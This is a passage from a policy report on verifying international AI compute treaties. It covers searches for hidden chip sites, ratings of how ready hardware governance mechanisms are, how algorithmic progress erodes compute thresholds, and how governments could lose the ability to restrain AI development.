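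Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a research and campaign group, conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that the search for hidden chips would be the first check to fail as thresholds drop. The other checks have a fallback. Inspectors can have the power cut at a site whose work they cannot verify, and governments can halt chip production if they cannot track it, but neither measure helps with a site that nobody has found.

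Epoch AI used public records to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but identified the buildings that housed only 15%. It looked only for large sites, so a government could do better. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would leave about a million chips, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for. The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to miss only 1.5% of older chips, but it assumes both governments help them.

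Large data centres are much easier to find than small ones. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment. In one test, a program that searched satellite images for data centres found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. There are also many more small sites to check. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100-equivalents.

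These figures assume that the owner is not trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They add that the 10,000 figure comes from a single public study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. If governments tracked all new chips, they would need to search for hidden sites mainly when the agreement began, so each year of untracked production before then makes that search harder.

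### What is ready and what is not

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms. The table sorts the main ones by layer. The entries for developers also draw on Baker and colleagues, who considered staff as a source of evidence.

| Layer | Usable now | Needs engineering | Needs research | Speculative |
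|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Export controls, trade data, monitoring of factories | Chip registry, location checks by software | Off-switches, tamper-resistant location checks | Connection limits built into chips |
| Facilities | Inspections, power monitoring, cloud providers' records | Identity checks on cloud customers | Trusted devices that monitor the chips | None rated |
| Training runs | Reports of computation used | Recognising training when the operator may be dishonest | FLOP meters on chips, cryptographic proof of how a model was trained | Runs that start only with several parties' digital approval |
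| Developers | Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews | None rated | Secure proof that a model has passed a required test | None rated |

Most of the mechanisms that are ready are suited to a national regulator dealing with cooperative companies. A treaty between rivals needs more tools that still require research. For example, software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but Ansari found no systematic tests against an operator trying to mislead it.

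By these ratings, Belfield's registry and location checks need only engineering work. Ansari reports that the location checks would cost less than $1 million over several years. Belfield's plan to block large training runs until several parties approve them is speculative, and nobody has built a prototype. Chip controls like Aguirre's still need research if they are to resist a government.

Ansari argues that the chips do not have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering by a government would leave evidence that inspectors could find later, much as IAEA safeguards work. Even so, on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If that work had started when the paper appeared in April 2026, it would finish between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari estimates that chip production may stop being concentrated enough to impose such controls as early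 as 2032 or as late as 2036.

Baker and colleagues are more hopeful because they would not rely on any one technology. They describe six largely independent methods of verification:

- security features built into chips
- devices that read the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure signs of activity such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

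Each method could eventually provide evidence on all four points, so using them together would give some protection if one failed. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, there would be an 87.5% chance that at least one would expose it.

Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soonest, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to the project. After consulting 18 experts, Baker and colleagues had a plausible answer to every technical problem they had identified, but many of those answers are designs that nobody has built or tested under attack.

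The study's findings also apply only to large-scale activity, which it defines as thousands of chips working for several months. Two thousand H100-equivalents running for 60 days at 40% of peak speed would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times MIRI's cap. The study therefore offers more support for the thresholds of Belfield, ControlAI and Aguirre than for MIRI's lower cap.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that states cannot yet verify rules on the work data centres do, but could after five years of serious effort. One of their schemes would install simple verification devices in data centres and build a shared data centre that both sides had checked. The shared centre could test one country's records without revealing their contents to the other.

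This estimate already allows for difficult conditions. Harack and colleagues assume that developers can train large models across many small sites, that algorithms may improve quickly, and that the rules may have to cover secret military uses. For AI-enabled weapons, however, they expect only limited verification even after five years.

They also found that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a common project. A joint laboratory such as MAGIC would therefore be much easier to verify than the proposed accompanying ban on everyone else.

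A government that wanted an agreement sooner would have to accept more intrusion. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace missing technology, since inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras at once. This makes early verification largely a political problem. In Gan's model, a pause ends when the burden of the monitoring needed to deter cheating outweighs the benefit of the pause, and foreign inspectors in every large data centre would be a considerable burden.

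### How quickly a fixed threshold wears out

A compute threshold loses force as algorithms improve, even if everyone obeys it. Suppose an ability takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, roughly the size of the largest runs in the Epoch AI figure that a critic of the MIRI agreement cited. The time until a developer can reach the same ability within a given threshold is:

years = ln(computation needed today ÷ threshold) ÷ ln(yearly improvement)

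For a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, the computation has to fall by a factor of 500. This takes about 5.7 years if it falls threefold each year (ln(500) ÷ ln(3)), and about 3.5 years if it falls sixfold.

| Yearly fall in computation | Years to 10²⁶ FLOP | Years to 10²⁵ FLOP | Years to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.3 | 5.6 | 9.0 |
| 3-fold | 1.5 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| 6-fold | 0.9 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 60-fold | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

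Under Belfield's plan, companies would notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, a model as capable as one that takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today could be trained without notification in about 18 months. It would fall below ControlAI's licensing threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about three and a half years.

Researchers disagree about which row is most accurate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold a year, based on a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale and found faster progress than earlier work had. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports their estimate as about sixfold. *The Closing Window* cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold.

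Part of the disagreement is about what counts as better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes that help large runs more than small ones: the adoption of the transformer, the design behind current language models, and later a better balance between a model's size and its training data. If small runs have gained much less than large ones, a low cap might last longer than the table implies.

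*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that a lasting cap on computation might also lead researchers to develop algorithms that make better use of small runs. Past algorithmic progress took place while computing power was growing quickly, so it may be a poor guide to progress under a treaty.

Individual companies can also differ widely from the average. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the computation needed for a given capability varied by a factor of up to 61 between developers, while improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency only 7.5-fold over the period studied. A safe threshold would have to allow for the most efficient developer, whose methods may be secret.

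The pace could also increase if AI systems do more of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. Research kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. The share was zero among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and 85% among the fifth with the fastest. The result therefore depends heavily on the rate of efficiency gains, and existing estimates of that rate differ roughly tenfold. The model leaves out the shortages of computation for training and experiments that a treaty would create, so it does not show that a cap would fail.

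Better algorithms would undermine the search for hidden sites before they undermined a low cap. Completing a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days takes about 146,000 H100-equivalents at 40% of peak speed. If the computation needed for the same result fell threefold a year, a developer could match that run with fewer than 10,000 H100-equivalents after 2.4 years. If it fell sixfold a year, they could do so after 1.5 years. Satellites could then no longer reliably find the site.

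Both dates fall well within the five years that Harack and colleagues expect verification to take. After five years of threefold annual progress, the run in this example would need only about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the scale that Baker and colleagues set out to verify. Developers of verification tools should therefore plan for the runs that will matter when the tools are ready, which may be hundreds of times smaller than today's.

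### Lowering the threshold or restricting research

A treaty can respond by lowering its threshold as fast as algorithms improve. The 2023 compute cap treaty would require a review of its thresholds at least once a year, and the agency Aguirre proposes could lower his caps. This approach is simple in principle and leaves researchers free to publish, but it works only while the threshold stays above the smallest amount of computation that inspectors can monitor. If MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP fell to a third of its level each year, it would reach 10²² in about four years, which 16 H100s can perform in two weeks. Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ would take about ten and a half years to reach 10²² at the same rate.

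This explains why the MIRI agreement restricts research, while plans with higher thresholds mostly do not. The agreement's cap is already so low that inspectors would soon have to monitor individual machines. Even imperfect restrictions would give them more time by slowing research. If the restrictions reduced the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.5-fold, the 500-fold fall in the earlier example would take about 15 years instead of 5.7.

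Research is harder to monitor than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* catalogues 28 possible mechanisms, including whistleblowers, automated code reviews and sting operations. It leaves open which research a treaty should prohibit, so inspectors would need a definition before using any of these mechanisms. As MIRI's team argued, the small number of frontier researchers would make inspectors' work easier, but this would help less if AI systems could do the research themselves.

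### Reinforcement learning and heavy use of inference

Limits on training runs work best when most of a model's ability comes from one large run. Developers now also rely on reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, so some of the computation resembles ordinary use of a finished model.

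The treaty has to specify how much of the training after the first run counts towards its compute cap. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²³ FLOP for the first run and the same amount for reinforcement learning. If only the first run counts, as Heim and Koessler preferred, the model is below a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. If both count, the total is 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which exceeds the cap. MIRI's separate limit on post-training would prohibit the reinforcement learning under either count.

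Inspectors may also find it harder to tell whether chips are running training or inference. Ansari warns that current methods depend on the two having different patterns of activity, and that these patterns may become more alike. Rules that permit inference everywhere but restrict training to a few sites would then become the hardest to verify. Plan A's division between inference centres and research centres depends on telling the two apart, unless the hardware makes training impractical.

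A cap on training computation does not limit inference, the computation a finished model uses to produce answers. If a model produces 100 times as much text before answering, it uses at least 100 times as much computation, but its training total stays the same. Ansari found no comprehensive framework for governing inference computation.

Limits on computing speed could restrict some of this use. Koopmanschap and Barten list a ceiling of 10²⁰ FLOP/s in Aguirre's plan and 10¹⁹ FLOP/s in the full version of *A Narrow Path*. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of MIRI points out that monitoring large sites might still be enough if dangerous abilities required so much inference that it had to run on large clusters. Inspectors would then have to check what the models were doing, as well as whether anyone was training a new one.

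### How governments could lose the option to act

Barnett's main question is whether governments that later decided to restrain AI would still be able to. He takes the MIRI agreement as his model and examines 15 developments that could make such restraint much harder or impossible. He judges how easily each could be undone:

| Could governments undo it? | Developments |
|---|---|
| Yes | Failures of chip monitoring, the influence of AI companies, refusal of inspections, weak enforcement |
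| With difficulty | Untracked existing chips, untracked production, distributed training, failed research limits, society's dependence on AI, geopolitical change |
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms, new methods and greater use of inference, and the creation, release or independent spread of a catastrophically dangerous model |

The main obstacle in the top row is political, while in the bottom row it is the spread of knowledge. A government that refuses inspectors this year may admit them after a crisis, but nobody can erase knowledge of an algorithm once it has spread. The developments also make one another worse. Untracked chips are more dangerous when each chip can do more, and checks on smaller sites are more intrusive, which gives states another reason to refuse them.

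Like Shavit, Barnett argues that training is much easier to restrain than use. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it. His argument also covers models that could substantially speed up the creation of a dangerous successor, since these could drive rapid progress through inference alone. Once such a model exists, its owner cannot prove to a rival that every copy is gone. Governments would then have to monitor inference, possibly on very small clusters. Barnett concludes that governments must act before anyone trains such a model.

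He also thinks they may not recognise the last moment to do so. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before a model is trained what it will be able to do. He therefore recommends that governments prepare now by locating existing chips, requiring location checks on new ones, keeping chip-making equipment from spreading and paying for better monitoring tools. They would also make developers report on their models' abilities, and the United States and China would begin to share information about their largest data centres.

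These preparations are easier to justify than any particular deadline. The ratings in the table are Barnett's own judgements, and a warning that the point of no return is invisible would apply equally in any year. But most of the measures would also support Belfield's chip agreement or the conditional treaty, so a government could find them useful without accepting MIRI's view of the danger. Barnett acknowledges that close monitoring matters less to governments that would accept weaker assurance, for instance by relying mainly on legal liability.

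He suggests restricting small buyers' direct purchases of chips and offering them cloud access instead, which would keep the hardware in fewer places. A drawback, even if no treaty followed, is that the companies that own those places would have more control over who can use the chips.
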